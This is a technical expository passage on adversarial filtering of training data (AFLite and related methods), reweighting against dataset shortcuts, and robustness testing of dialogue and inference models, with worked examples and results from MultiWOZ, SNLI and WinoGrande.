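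Hard examples are more often mislabelled than easy ones. In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) recorded the probability that RoBERTa gave to each example's label after every pass through the training data. They called an example easy to learn if this probability was always high and hard to learn if it was always low. Many of the hard-to-learn examples were mislabelled. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) describes the same pattern using a measure of how much information a given family of models can extract from an input. A filter that keeps hard examples will therefore keep many labelling errors too.

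### The AFLite algorithm

AFLite stands for "lightweight adversarial filtering". Sakaguchi and colleagues ran it on about 53,000 problems with these steps:

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on 6,000 of the problems, then discard them. Use the resulting model to compute a vector for each of the remaining 47,000. These vectors stay fixed from then on.
2. Draw 10,000 problems at random and train a linear classifier to predict the answer from the vector. Record its predictions for all the other problems. Do this 64 times, with a new random draw each time.
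3. Give each problem a predictability score, which is the share of its recorded predictions that were correct.
4. Rank the problems by score and delete the top 500, but only those with a score of at least 0.75.
5. Go back to step 2 with the problems that remain. Stop when a round deletes fewer than 500 problems or when the dataset has shrunk to 10,000.

Adversarial filtering scores each example by how often classifiers predict it correctly when it is held out of their training data, because a classifier can get a training example right by memorising it. To get a held-out example right more often than chance, a classifier has to use a pattern that other examples share. That pattern may be a shortcut or part of the task, and the score does not distinguish between the two.

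Averaging over many random draws reduces the effect of luck. In the first round, each problem receives about 50 predictions, because each classifier leaves 37,000 of the 47,000 problems out of its training set. By the end, about 12,300 problems remain but the classifiers still train on 10,000, so each problem receives only about 12 predictions and the scores are less reliable.

Keeping the vectors fixed saves computation, since each round trains 64 small classifiers and never retrains RoBERTa. The rounds are necessary because each deletion changes the patterns in the remaining data. Le Bras and colleagues compared AFLite with a simpler filter that ranks the examples once, using a single model. RoBERTa reached 72.1% accuracy on SNLI after the simple filter and 62.6% after AFLite, with the same number of examples left. AFLite had therefore removed more of the patterns that RoBERTa could use,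 although the comparison doesn't separate the effect of more rounds from that of more classifiers.

### The goal that AFLite approximates

Le Bras and colleagues also worked out what an ideal filter would do. Let *S* be a subset of the dataset, Φ the representation and 𝓜 the family of classifiers. Set aside a random part *T* of the subset, train a classifier *M*ₜ on the rest, and write *f* for its accuracy on *T*. The average of this accuracy over all random choices of *T* is the representation bias of the subset:

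$$\mathcal{R}(\Phi, S, \mathcal{M}) = \mathbb{E}_{T}\left[ f_{M_T}\left(\Phi(X^T), Y^T\right) \right]$$

Here *X*ᵀ and *Y*ᵀ are the inputs and labels in *T*. The ideal filter finds the subset with the lowest representation bias among all subsets with at least *n* examples:

$$\mathcal{R}(\Phi, S^{*}, \mathcal{M}) = \min_{S \subseteq D,\ |S| \ge n} \mathcal{R}(\Phi, S, \mathcal{M})$$

where *D* is the full dataset and $S^{*}$ is the ideal subset. In this subset, learning from some of the examples helps the classifiers as little as possible with the others.

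Finding this subset by trying every possibility would take too much computation. Even with 40 examples, there are about 138 billion ways to keep 20, and the number of ways to choose *T* also grows exponentially with the size of each subset.

The second difficulty has a neat solution. If *T* always has the same size, the average accuracy over all splits equals the average of the examples' individual scores. Write *sᵢ* for the probability that a classifier predicts example *i* correctly when *i* is in *T*. Then

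$$\mathcal{R}(\Phi, S, \mathcal{M}) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} s_i$$

AFLite's predictability score estimates *sᵢ* from a limited number of splits. If four examples have scores of 1.0, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the representation bias is 0.70. Deleting the first example lowers it to 0.60 if the other scores stay the same.

Deleting an example usually changes the scores of the remaining ones, because the classifiers train without it. If the first two examples both link "I need to" to "cambridge", deleting the first may lower the second's score from 0.9 to 0.7, which would reduce the average further, to 0.53. But if the fourth example links "I need to" to "ely", its score may rise, because fewer examples now contradict it. A more careful filter would estimate these effects before each deletion. AFLite only deletes the highest-scoring examples and recomputes the scores afterwards, so it may miss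 the best subset.

AFLite worked as intended in the artificial test. The points lay in concentric circles, which a linear classifier cannot separate, but the added features gave it an easy way to tell the classes apart. On the version with the widest separation, filtering lowered the linear classifier's accuracy from 83.5% to 50.7%, about chance. A non-linear classifier that could learn the circles still scored 90.7%, down from 97.0%.

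This test favours AFLite because the linear classifiers could learn only the shortcut. In a booking dialogue, a linear classifier may also be able to extract the user's request from BERT's vector. A low representation bias would then mean that the filter had removed ordinary, well-formed requests as well as shortcuts.

### The version for entity prediction

AFLite needs a label for every example, and a whole reply has no single label. Yang and colleagues could use it because their entity predictor already treats each position in a reply as a separate instance with its own label. Yang and colleagues filter these instances as follows:

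1. Draw 30% of the instances at random, train a logistic regression on them, and record its predictions for the other 70%. Repeat this until there are 100 classifiers.
2. For each instance, compute the share of these predictions that were correct.
3. Delete every instance with a share of 0.75 or more.
4. Repeat with the remaining instances. Stop when a round deletes fewer than 500 instances, or after 100 rounds.
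5. Freeze BERT and train a new linear layer, with random starting weights, on the instances that are left.

On average, 70 of the 100 classifiers are not trained on a given instance. If 56 of those 70 predict its label correctly, its score is 0.80 and the filter removes it. An instance that only 50 predict correctly scores 0.71 and stays, though a later round may still remove it.

This procedure protects rare entities. Suppose an entity is the label of only three instances. When one of them is left out of a classifier's training sample, there is a 49% chance (0.7 × 0.7) that the sample contains neither of the other two. The classifier then cannot predict the entity, so the instance's score will average at most 0.51, even if the classifiers are otherwise perfect. An entity needs at least five instances before their expected scores can reach 0.75. The filter therefore removes mostly instances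 of common entities, as Yang and colleagues intended, without a rule about frequency.

Their version has no limit on how many instances a round can delete. Suppose 20,000 instances score at least 0.75 in the first round. With a limit of 500, AFLite would delete the 500 easiest and train new classifiers. Some of the remaining 19,500 might then score below 0.75, because the pattern that made them easy to classify had become weaker. Without a limit, the filter deletes all 20,000 at once, which is faster but may remove instances that a more gradual filter would keep.

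AFLite trains its classifiers on the same number of examples in every round, whereas Yang and colleagues train theirs on 30% of the remaining data. With the 30% sample, each instance still receives about 70 predictions per round, but the classifiers have fewer examples to learn from as the data shrink. This lowers some scores and can end the filtering even if shortcuts remain.

### What the study does not specify

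Yang and colleagues do not report which input features they gave the logistic regression. They could have used word counts, vectors from ordinary BERT, or vectors from BERT after contrastive training. With word counts, the classifier could easily learn that "I need to" predicts "cambridge", and the filter would delete conversations that fit this rule. If contrastive training had already removed the phrase from BERT's vectors, a classifier using those vectors could not learn the rule. It would have to rely on the rest of the input, including the request, so the filter might delete the conversations with the clearest requests and keep those with the shortcut.

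The treatment of "no entity" is also unclear. In a twelve-word reply with two entities, ten of the twelve instances have this label. A classifier that always chose "no entity" would get all ten right, so those instances would score close to 1 and the first round would delete nearly all of them. The new linear layer would then have few "no entity" examples to learn from.

This might do little harm, because the system needs an entity only where GPT-2 has written a placeholder. It could even help by making the predictor less likely to choose "no entity" at a placeholder. Alternatively, Yang and colleagues may have exempted these instances. Their chart of the filtering process covers only the ten most frequent entities, so it does not show whether they did.

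A third uncertainty is that some instances may score highly because of repetition within one conversation rather than a shortcut that many conversations share. Instances from the same conversation have much of their text in common. If a user discusses Mill House over several turns, the hotel's name may be the label of several instances with overlapping histories. A random sample of 30% of instances will often include at least one of them, so a classifier can recognise the conversation and predict the hotel for the others.

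Namjoo and colleagues avoided a similar problem by keeping both answers to a question on the same side of the split. Yang and colleagues could have kept each conversation together in the same way, but they describe only sampling instances at random.

### Replacing wrong answers and altering inputs

An earlier form of adversarial filtering keeps every question and changes the wrong answers. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, used it to build 113,000 multiple-choice questions about what happens next in a video. The right answer came from the video's own captions. A language model wrote 1,023 alternative endings for each question, and the filter chose among them:

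1. Train a classifier on 80% of the questions to tell the real endings from the machine-written ones.
2. For each of the other questions, find the wrong endings that the classifier ranks below the real one.
3. Replace up to two of these with endings from the pool that the classifier finds more plausible.
4. Split the questions again at random and repeat.

The classifier combined four models that used features such as length, common words and word order, which should not predict what happens next in a video. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to nearly chance. Crowd workers then checked the endings, because an ending that fools a classifier can also be a reasonable answer.

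The SWAG method needs a supply of new wrong answers. Sakaguchi and colleagues point out that if a machine writes these answers, a model may learn to recognise machine-written text instead of solving the task. AFLite avoids this risk because it only deletes examples. The SWAG method would also be hard to apply to Yang and colleagues' entity predictor, which chooses from one fixed list of labels, so no instance has its own wrong answers to replace.

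Adversarial training, unlike adversarial filtering, alters inputs to make a model fail and then trains the model on the altered versions. Removing hard examples can help there. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that altering the inputs makes every example harder, especially those that were already hard, so the model memorises these and becomes less robust. Yang and colleagues shorten inputs for contrastive training but use distorted inputs, such as reworded requests, only in their tests, so this result doesn't directly count against their filter.

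### Reweighting instead of deleting

Other methods keep the easy examples but reduce their influence. Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, first train a small, weak model and freeze it. They then train the main model so that the sum of the two models' scores gives the right answer, and use only the main model at test time. For a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes, let *w* be the weak model's score and *m* the main model's. The combined probability of the right answer is

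$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w+m)}}$$

and the strength of the training signal for the main model's score is 1 − *p*. Suppose the main model is undecided, so *m* = 0. If the weak model is also undecided (*w* = 0), the signal is 0.5, as in ordinary training. If the weak model is confident and right (*w* = 4), the signal drops to 0.02, and the example hardly counts. If it is confident and wrong (*w* = −4), the signal rises to 0.98.

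In MultiWOZ, a weak model might learn to predict "cambridge" whenever the user says "I need to". Reweighting would then reduce the influence of a conversation that fits this rule and increase the influence of one in which the user says "I need to" but wants Ely. Filtering would delete the conversation that fits the rule and leave the Ely conversation at its ordinary weight.

*Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) uses the same idea, but its first model receives only features already suspected of being shortcuts. The paper shows that reweighting is equivalent to deleting the biased examples if this model gives the correct label a probability of 1 on every biased example and provides no information about the others. Real models rarely meet these conditions, so He and colleagues compared reweighting and deletion directly.

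They trained BERT on the inference dataset MNLI. Their first model used hand-picked features, such as negation and the words the two sentences share. They then trained one version of BERT with reweighting and another only on the examples the first model got wrong. The table gives accuracy on MNLI and F1 on part of HANS, a test of sentence pairs with many words in common, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor".

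| Training | MNLI accuracy | HANS F1, second sentence follows | HANS F1, second sentence does not follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5 | 67.2 | 7.8 |
| Reweighting | 81.7 | 77.4 | 70.9 |
| Deletion | 51.7 | 10.0 | 66.0 |

Ordinary BERT nearly always answered that the second sentence followed from the first. BERT trained without the deleted examples nearly always answered that it did not. This is probably because deletion removed most of the examples in which the sentences shared words and the second followed from the first, so BERT learned the reverse rule from the remaining data. However, when the first model used only the hypothesis, deletion beat reweighting on another part of HANS, though its accuracy on MNLI was 65.5%, compared with 84.3% for reweighting.

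He and colleagues liken their deletion method to adversarial filtering, but it uses one classifier and one pass. AFLite trains new classifiers after each small deletion, so if a reverse rule emerges, they can learn it and the filter can remove examples that fit it. Yang and colleagues' filter also trains new classifiers each round, but it doesn't limit deletions, so a single round could remove most of the conversations that link "I need to" to "cambridge". The phrase would then be evidence against "cambridge", and a later round would correct this only if the new classifiers could predict the remaining labels at least 75% of the time.

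## What filtering does to the data and to what is learned

After three rounds of filtering, the ten most frequent entities in MultiWOZ were more evenly distributed. Yang and colleagues found that the filter removed more instances of the more frequent entities, including almost 5,000 of the most frequent one, "centre". They believe the flatter distribution discourages the model from using shortcuts that lead to common answers. But the counts could look much the same if the filter had only evened out the labels and left the shortcuts in place.

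### Why classifiers find common labels easy

To choose between two labels, a classifier in effect combines the evidence in the input with how common each label is. For the labels "centre" and "north" and an input *x*, the odds are

$$\frac{P(\text{centre} \mid x)}{P(\text{north} \mid x)} = \frac{N_{\text{centre}}}{N_{\text{north}}} \times \frac{P(x \mid \text{centre})}{P(x \mid \text{north})}$$

where *N* is the number of training instances with each label. Suppose 800 instances have the label "centre" and 100 have the label "north". The phrase "somewhere quiet" occurs in 10% of the "centre" instances and 40% of the "north" ones. It is four times as common with "north", but "centre" is eight times as common overall, so a classifier that knows only this phrase always answers "centre". It gets all 800 "centre" instances right and all 100 "north" instances wrong. With 100 instances of each label,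 it would get 40 of the "north" instances right and 10 of the "centre" ones wrong.

A filter without a limit on deletions would remove all 800 "centre" instances at once. The actual filter left a flatter distribution, which suggests that its classifiers also used the conversations' content.

The filter's classifiers may have used the request itself. Users often name the area they want. If a user asks for a hotel in the centre and the reply repeats "centre", a classifier can predict that word from the request. A hotel's name is harder to predict because the human clerk could choose any hotel that fitted. If five hotels fit and clerks choose among them evenly, no classifier can be right much more than a fifth of the time, so the filter keeps the instance. The filter may therefore delete instances in which the request determines the answer and keep instances in which the clerk chose arbitrarily.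 Yang and colleagues give no examples of what their filter removed, so this is unconfirmed.

Two comparisons would help to separate these explanations, but the study reports neither. Training on a random subset of the same size would show the effect of having less data with the same skew. The second comparison is training on a class-balanced subset, with as many instances of each entity as the filter kept, but chosen at random. If that model did as well as one trained on the filtered data, the benefit would come from the more even label distribution, and if it did worse, the filter's choice of instances would matter too.

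A filter can also be checked without training a model, by comparing the share of "cambridge" instances that contain "I need to" before and after filtering. A filter that removes the shortcut should lower that share, whereas random deletion leaves it about the same.

### Filtering when no label is much more common

In WinoGrande, label frequency cannot explain what AFLite removes. Crowd workers wrote the problems as twins, two nearly identical sentences with opposite answers, so neither answer option is much more common than the other. Sakaguchi and colleagues measured how well RoBERTa's vectors separated the two options before and after filtering. They reduced each vector to its position along the direction in which the vectors vary most, and compared the distributions *P* and *Q* of these positions for the two options with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

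$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The divergence is 0 if the distributions are the same. It was 2.53 for the full dataset and 2.51 after random deletion. A word-level filter, which kept only twins whose words were about equally associated with the first option, lowered it to 2.42. AFLite lowered it to 0.12.

AFLite chose which examples to delete using those same vectors, so a large drop was expected. The comparison shows that neither a smaller dataset nor a filter on individual words has this effect, but it does not establish that the pattern in the vectors was a shortcut.

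SNLI's three labels were also about equally common at first, but Le Bras and colleagues note that after AFLite filtering the dataset has many more neutral examples than contradictions. This is probably because many contradictions contain telltale words, such as "nobody", that make them easy to predict. AFLite removes predictable examples, so it can unbalance a dataset like SNLI even though it tends to even out skewed labels like MultiWOZ's.

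### What models learn from the filtered data

Le Bras and colleagues included a control for training set size, which is missing for MultiWOZ. They trained RoBERTa separately on all 550,000 SNLI examples, on the 182,000 that AFLite kept, and on a random subset of 182,000. They tested the three models, without further training, on datasets that other researchers built to expose shortcuts. The table gives accuracy averaged over five runs.

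| Test | Full data | Random third | Filtered third |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, lexical overlap | 88.4 | 56.6 | 94.1 |
| HANS, subsequence | 28.2 | 19.6 | 46.3 |
| HANS, constituent | 21.7 | 13.8 | 38.5 |
| World knowledge and common sense | 51.8 | 56.4 | 53.9 |
| Stress test, competence | 77.9 | 68.4 | 79.1 |
| Stress test, noise such as typos | 79.8 | 78.6 | 79.5 |

In the lexical-overlap part of HANS, the second sentence uses only words from the first. In the subsequence part, it is an unbroken run of words from the first, and in the constituent part, it is a complete grammatical unit of the first. Training on the filtered third of the data gave higher scores on all three parts than training on the full data, although the constituent score varied widely between runs. Training on the random third gave lower scores than the full data on all three, so the gain did not come from having fewer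 examples. Training on the filtered third gave slightly lower scores than the full data on sentences that test who did what to whom (69.9% against 72.6%) and on sentences with irrelevant text added (72.0% against 73.5%).

The HANS scores cover only pairs in which the second sentence does not follow from the first. A model that always answered "does not follow" would score 100%, and BERT came close to doing this when He, Zha and Wang deleted all the examples that a biased model got right. Scores on the other half of HANS would show whether filtering had made the model better at telling the two kinds of pair apart or only less likely to answer "follows".

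Some evidence suggests that filtering improves judgement. Adversarial NLI is a dataset of inference problems that people wrote in three rounds to fool existing models. After further training on each round, the model first trained on filtered SNLI scored 65.1%, 49.1% and 52.8%, compared with 58.5%, 48.3% and 50.1% for the model first trained on the full data. Le Bras and colleagues did not include a random subset for comparison or repeat the test over several runs.

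Deleting photographs from an image dataset made classifiers less accurate on difficult photographs, even when a filter chose which ones to keep. Le Bras and colleagues used AFLite to keep 40% of the photographs in ImageNet. The photographs it kept were more varied than those it removed, and included a monarch butterfly's cocoon and chickadees in unusual poses. The researchers then tested image classifiers on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. Their strongest classifier scored 10.4% after training on the filtered photographs, 8.5% after training on a random 40%, and 20.6% after training on all of them.

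Le Bras and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. RoBERTa had already learned a great deal from ordinary text, while the image classifiers learned only from ImageNet. ImageNet also has many classes and a skewed distribution, which makes it harder to find a small subset that is good enough. Like RoBERTa, the BERT model in Yang and colleagues' entity predictor had learned from ordinary text before it was trained on MultiWOZ. Its task is closer to ImageNet, though, because it has to choose from many entities, most of them rare. It is therefore uncertain whether the SNLI results carry over to dialogue.

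### Choosing ambiguous examples instead

Swayamdipta and colleagues compared AFLite with other ways of choosing a third of WinoGrande's training data. They used the probability *p* that RoBERTa gave to the right label of example *i* after each of *E* training passes. The average is the example's confidence and the standard deviation is its variability:

$$\mu_i = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_{i,e}, \qquad \sigma_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} (p_{i,e} - \mu_i)^2}$$

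If the probabilities are 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, confidence is 0.50 and variability is 0.35. Swayamdipta and colleagues call such examples ambiguous, because the model's predictions for them keep changing.

They trained new models on the different thirds and tested them on WinoGrande and on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 similar problems written by experts.

| Training data | WinoGrande | Winograd Schema Challenge |
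|---|---|---|
| All | 79.7 | 86.0 |
| Random third | 73.3 | 85.6 |
| Third with the highest confidence | 69.4 | 83.9 |
| Third chosen by AFLite | 76.8 | 86.6 |
| Hardest third to learn | 77.9 | 87.2 |
| Most ambiguous third | 78.7 | 87.6 |

AFLite's selection beat the random third on both tests, but the most ambiguous third did better still. The differences on the expert-written problems are small, since one percentage point is about three problems. The WinoGrande test problems had also been filtered with AFLite, which may favour models trained on hard examples.

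Easy examples were necessary when the training set was small. RoBERTa learned well from the most ambiguous 25% of WinoGrande, but with the most ambiguous 17% it did no better than chance, even after several restarts. It could still learn from a random 17%. Replacing a tenth of the ambiguous examples with easy ones was enough to make training work again, although replacing too many lowered accuracy.

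Yang and colleagues' filter sets no minimum size for the dataset, so it could leave too few easy examples. Their model may need fewer easy examples than RoBERTa did, because only its final layer learns from the filtered data, but they do not report how many instances remained after filtering.

### Good examples lost and bad ones kept

AFLite removed some SNLI examples that are easy for good reasons, such as the smiling man in the green apron, and kept others that are harder. In one pair it kept, people throw tomatoes at each other and the second sentence says they are having a food fight, which takes some knowledge of the world to infer. A model trained only on the harder examples may still handle the easier ones, particularly if it has also learned from ordinary text. The results on HANS and Adversarial NLI suggest that removing the easy examples did little harm on those tests.

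The filter also keeps examples with doubtful labels. In one pair it kept, the first sentence describes an older gentleman speaking at a podium, and the second is "A man giving a speech". The official label is neutral, meaning the second sentence might or might not be true, but many readers would say it follows from the first.

To estimate how common mislabelled examples are, Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped the labels of 1% of WinoGrande's training examples and retrained RoBERTa. They then trained a simple classifier to recognise the flipped examples by RoBERTa's low confidence in their labels, and applied it to the original data. It flagged 31 of about 40,000 examples in WinoGrande and about 15,000 of 500,000 in SNLI. Two of the researchers relabelled a sample and found that 67% of the flagged WinoGrande examples and 76% of the flagged SNLI examples were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared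 with 13% and 4% of the unflagged examples.

Filtering can concentrate these errors. The flagged examples are about 3% of SNLI. If AFLite kept all of them, they would make up about 8% of a filtered set of 182,000.

Even so, training on hard examples can improve results despite the errors among them. The hardest third of WinoGrande, a dataset with few errors, gave better results than a random third. The benefit was smaller for SNLI, which has more errors. On a set of handcrafted inference problems, RoBERTa scored 62.0% after training on the hardest third of SNLI, 60.4% after a random third, 61.8% after the full data and 63.5% after the most ambiguous third. A filter that also removed examples the model almost never gets right might therefore do better than AFLite, which removes only easy examples.

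This would be difficult for MultiWOZ, where a low score can mean that the label is wrong, the entity is rare, or the clerk picked one of several suitable hotels. A filter that removed the hardest instances would delete many rare entities, which Yang and colleagues wanted their model to learn.

### Filtered data as a test

AFLite can also make a benchmark harder. Le Bras and colleagues ran a stricter version that reduced SNLI to 92,000 training examples and filtered the test examples in the same way. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 62.6%. When trained on a random 92,000 examples and tested on the ordinary test examples, it scored 88.3%, so the smaller training set explains little of the fall. The accuracy of a RoBERTa model given only the hypothesis fell from 72.0% to 48.5%.

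Human accuracy also fell after filtering, from 88.1% to 77.8%, which Le Bras and colleagues calculated from five annotators' labels. RoBERTa scored higher than people on the full dataset but 15 points lower than people on the filtered one. The researchers take this as a sign that earlier scores overestimated what models could do. But AFLite had used RoBERTa's vectors to choose which examples to delete, so RoBERTa was bound to do badly on the rest.

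In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) examined this problem by training 18 language models on unfiltered data and applying AFLite only to the test examples, with each model in turn supplying the vectors. They used the inference datasets SNLI and MNLI and two sets of multiple-choice questions about common sense.

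Filtering with stronger models produced harder tests. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test set, but none scored above 45% after it was filtered with the strongest model. Guessing would score about 33%. The ranking of the models also depended on which one was used for filtering. When the test was filtered with a model's own vectors, that model nearly always fell in the ranking, often by several places, and never rose.

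Phang and colleagues note that some instability is expected, because small differences can change the order when all scores are close to chance. They think a filter that combines several models might be fairer. They also found that human annotators agreed less on the remaining examples when the filtering model was stronger, a problem that combining models would not solve. They do not regard disagreement as a fault in itself, but argue that a test with many examples that annotators disagree on should compare a model's predictions with the whole spread of human answers instead of a single official label.

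The unfairness does not affect Yang and colleagues' results, because they filtered only training data, but the finding about disagreement is more relevant to them. Entity F1 also scores against a single official answer, and a filter that keeps unpredictable hotel names would leave the model training on many answers that another clerk might not have given.

### Whether WinoGrande escaped surface cues

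WinoGrande is the best-known dataset made with AFLite. Its problems were written in pairs, or twins, which guard against simple rules. For example, one of the original Winograd problems is "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large", and its twin ends in "small". A rule such as "choose the noun nearest to the pronoun" gets one right and the other wrong. After filtering, 12,282 WinoGrande problems remained, and about a third of them had lost their twin. If AFLite removes the twin that the rule gets right, the remaining problem favors the opposite rule.

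Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, criticize WinoGrande for another reason. They argue that its crowdsourced problems are often flawed and do not come close to meeting the guidelines for the original challenge, which ruled out problems that a system could solve from word associations alone.

In *WinoWhat*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) reworded WinoGrande's validation problems so that the blank came at the end of the sentence. All ten open models they tested, released between 2022 and 2024, did worse on the reworded problems. Accuracy fell from 78% to 70% for the largest LLaMA 2 model and from 69% to 58% for the smallest; guessing would give 50%. Gevers and colleagues suggest that AFLite's protection against surface cues may no longer work for large language models.

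Pythia, another family of open models, had none of the validation problems in its training data. Its accuracy on the original problems still rose from 54% to 63% between the smallest and largest versions, while its accuracy on the reworded ones stayed between 52% and 53%. Memorisation of the original wording cannot easily explain this gap.

The scoring method may explain some of this, because it changed along with the wording. For an original problem, the researchers put each option in the blank and compared the probabilities the model gave to the words that followed, such as "is too large". For a reworded problem, they compared the probabilities of the options themselves. This second method adds up probabilities in a way that tends to favour short or common options, whatever the sentence means. Some rewordings may also have been poor, since all three annotators accepted only 85% of a sample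 of 100. Rewording the sentences but leaving the blank in the middle would allow the same scoring for both kinds of problem.

The results therefore cast doubt on WinoGrande but do not show which cues it still contains. AFLite removed patterns that linear classifiers could find in the vectors of one model from 2019, and later models may rely on different patterns.

### Removing easy examples when training current models

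Developers of large language models now often remove easy problems during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem several times and learns from a score for each attempt. Their main reason is efficiency. In a common method, the training signal for attempt *i* is its score *rᵢ* relative to the other attempts at the same problem:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

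If six of eight attempts are right, each right attempt has a signal of +0.58 and each wrong one has −1.73. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every score equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

After each training pass, *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) removes the mathematics problems that the model solved in every attempt or in none. It puts easy problems back with a probability of 1%, because the model may otherwise forget how to solve them. With this filtering, about 90% of the training samples provide a useful signal, and accuracy is more stable during training. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) applies a similar rule before training starts, based on another model's attempts. This cuts a collection of about 89,000 programming problems to 11,937.

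Here an "easy" problem is one that the model being trained already solves, whereas for AFLite it is one whose answer a simple classifier can predict. In *Train at Moving Edge* (2026), the easy problems that training often skips are mostly simple computations and routine uses of formulas, which need not involve any shortcut. If the model does solve some problems by a shortcut, dropping them stops training from rewarding the shortcut further, but the model will unlearn it only if the shortcut fails on some of the remaining problems.

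*DARE* (2026) includes the random control that Yang and colleagues lack. Choosing problems by estimated difficulty gave 69.4% overall accuracy, compared with 67.4% for random choice. The gain came from the four easier levels of the test. On the hardest level, random choice did slightly better, at 45.5% against 44.8%. Here too the aim was faster and more effective training, and the comparison does not test whether the model relied less on shortcuts.

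Removing hard examples can work better than removing easy ones. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) reports results for a Llama model trained with direct preference optimization (DPO). After training without the hardest 70% of prompts, the model won 39.5% of comparisons on a test of general helpfulness, adjusted for answer length. It won 36.4% after training on all the prompts and 35.1% after training on a random subset.

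## What the robustness tests measure

A dialogue system that copes with typing errors may still fail when a user asks for an unusual combination of things. Models are robust to particular changes in the data, so calling a model robust means little unless you say which change. Yang and colleagues tested four kinds of change. They altered the users' messages, split MultiWOZ so that the training and test data shared fewer phrases, left one domain out of training, and tested on other datasets.

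Write *f*(*x*) for the model's answer to an input *x*, *y*(*x*) for the right answer, and *T* for the change. A model that answers *x* correctly is robust to *T* on that input if

$$f(T(x)) = y(T(x))$$

When a robustness test changes an input, the correct answer may stay the same or change. Replacing "I need to" with "I'd like to" should not affect the answer, but replacing "Ely" with "Norwich" should. Liu, Takanobu and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Testing of Language Understanding in Task-Oriented Dialog*, call a test an invariance test if the answer should stay the same and a directional expectation test if it should change. A tester who keeps the old labels assumes that none of the changes affect the correct answer.

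Total scores can also hide instability. Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *FLUKE*, therefore compare each example with its altered version. Let *oᵢ* be 1 if the model gets original example *i* right and 0 if not, and let *mᵢ* be the same for the altered version. Their "unrobustness" score is

$$U = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |m_i - o_i|$$

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 examples right before and after the change, but ten right answers become wrong and ten wrong ones become right. Its accuracy is the same, but *U* is 20. Otmakhova and colleagues count the improvements too, because these also suggest that the model depends on the text's phrasing. Yang and colleagues report only totals for each test set.

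### Altered user messages

For the first test, Yang and colleagues trained each system on ordinary MultiWOZ dialogues, then altered the users' messages in the test set to imitate users who express the same need in other words. They made four versions, using word paraphrase, word deletion, sentence paraphrase and sentence insertion. A system that predicts "Cambridge" from the phrase "I need to" should do worse when that phrase is gone, while a system that uses the request should not.

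They made the changes with nlpaug, an open-source library, and kept its default settings. The library has several functions for paraphrasing, and they do not say which ones they used, so the exact changes are unclear. The library's download page, PyPI's *Natural language processing augmentation library for deep neural networks*, lists functions that take synonyms from a dictionary, choose words with similar vectors, or translate a sentence into another language and back. Words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar vectors, so a function that relies on vectors could replace "cheap" with "expensive". Translating back and forth is less likely to do this.

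Word deletion more obviously risks removing words that matter to the request. The current version of nlpaug deletes about 30% of the words by default, with a minimum of one and a maximum of ten, and exempts none of them. "I need to find a moderately priced hotel" has eight words. If the function deletes two at random, 7 of the 28 possible pairs include "moderately", so the request would lose its price range a quarter of the time. It would lose at least one of its three most important words, "moderately", "priced" and "hotel", in 18 of the 28 pairs, or 64% of the time.

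Once "moderately" is deleted, the request no longer states a price range, so a good system would ask for one or offer hotels in any range. But the reference reply is still the one the human clerk wrote for a user who wanted a moderately priced hotel. A system can match it by finding the price range elsewhere in the conversation, by guessing a common value, or by having ignored the word in the first place. Only the first of these is the kind of robustness a user would care about, and a system that asks about the price loses points. Deletion can even reverse a request, for instance by removing "don't" from "I don't want a hotel in the centre".

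Sentence insertion has a similar problem. By default, nlpaug has GPT-2 continue the user's message until it completes a sentence or reaches 30 steps, and does not check what the new sentence means. The reference reply stays the same whether GPT-2 adds a remark about the weather, which the system should ignore, or "It should be in the north", which the system should act on.

Yang and colleagues report no human check of the altered messages, so the share whose reference reply no longer fits is unknown. Outdated references could therefore lower the score, as could shortcuts and sensitivity to noise.

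Because every system received the same messages, the comparison still shows which of them recovered more of the original entities from damaged text. But contrastive training had already given BERT practice with incomplete text, so a good score on word deletion doesn't necessarily mean the training removed a shortcut.

### Models that react too little

A model is excessively invariant if its answer stays the same when the right answer changes. Invariance tests cannot detect this fault. A system that answers "centre" to every request passes all of them because no rewording changes its answer. Its accuracy would be poor, but above zero on a dataset where "centre" is the most common entity.

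The contrastive remedy could cause this fault if its list of suspect phrases includes parts of the request, such as "arrive in cambridge". The matching test would replace "moderately" with "cheaply" and check that the price in the reply changes. Yang and colleagues include no such test. Elazar and colleagues swapped premises in inference datasets so that the answer should have changed, and their results show that the fault is common enough to look for.

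Otmakhova and colleagues built a set of tests that includes both edits that change the correct label and edits that don't. They used GPT-4o to make 17 kinds of small edits to test examples, ranging from misspellings to negation and dialect. For four classification tasks, including detecting contradictions in dialogue, annotators first checked that each edited text was fluent and contained the intended change. They then labelled the text without seeing the original label, and the researchers discarded examples that had become ambiguous. A model counts as robust only if its answer changes when the label changes and otherwise stays the same.

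The eight models tested ranged from BERT to GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1. Fluent edits, such as a change of style or sentence structure, generally did more damage than corrupted letters, and negation was especially harmful. Larger models were more robust only to superficial edits. On some tasks, models trained to reason step by step were less robust than ordinary language models. The score *U* combines cases where a model wrongly kept its answer with cases where it wrongly changed it, so the results for negation are only partial evidence of excessive invariance. They do show that a test made of random deletions and misspellings can miss the most harmful changes.

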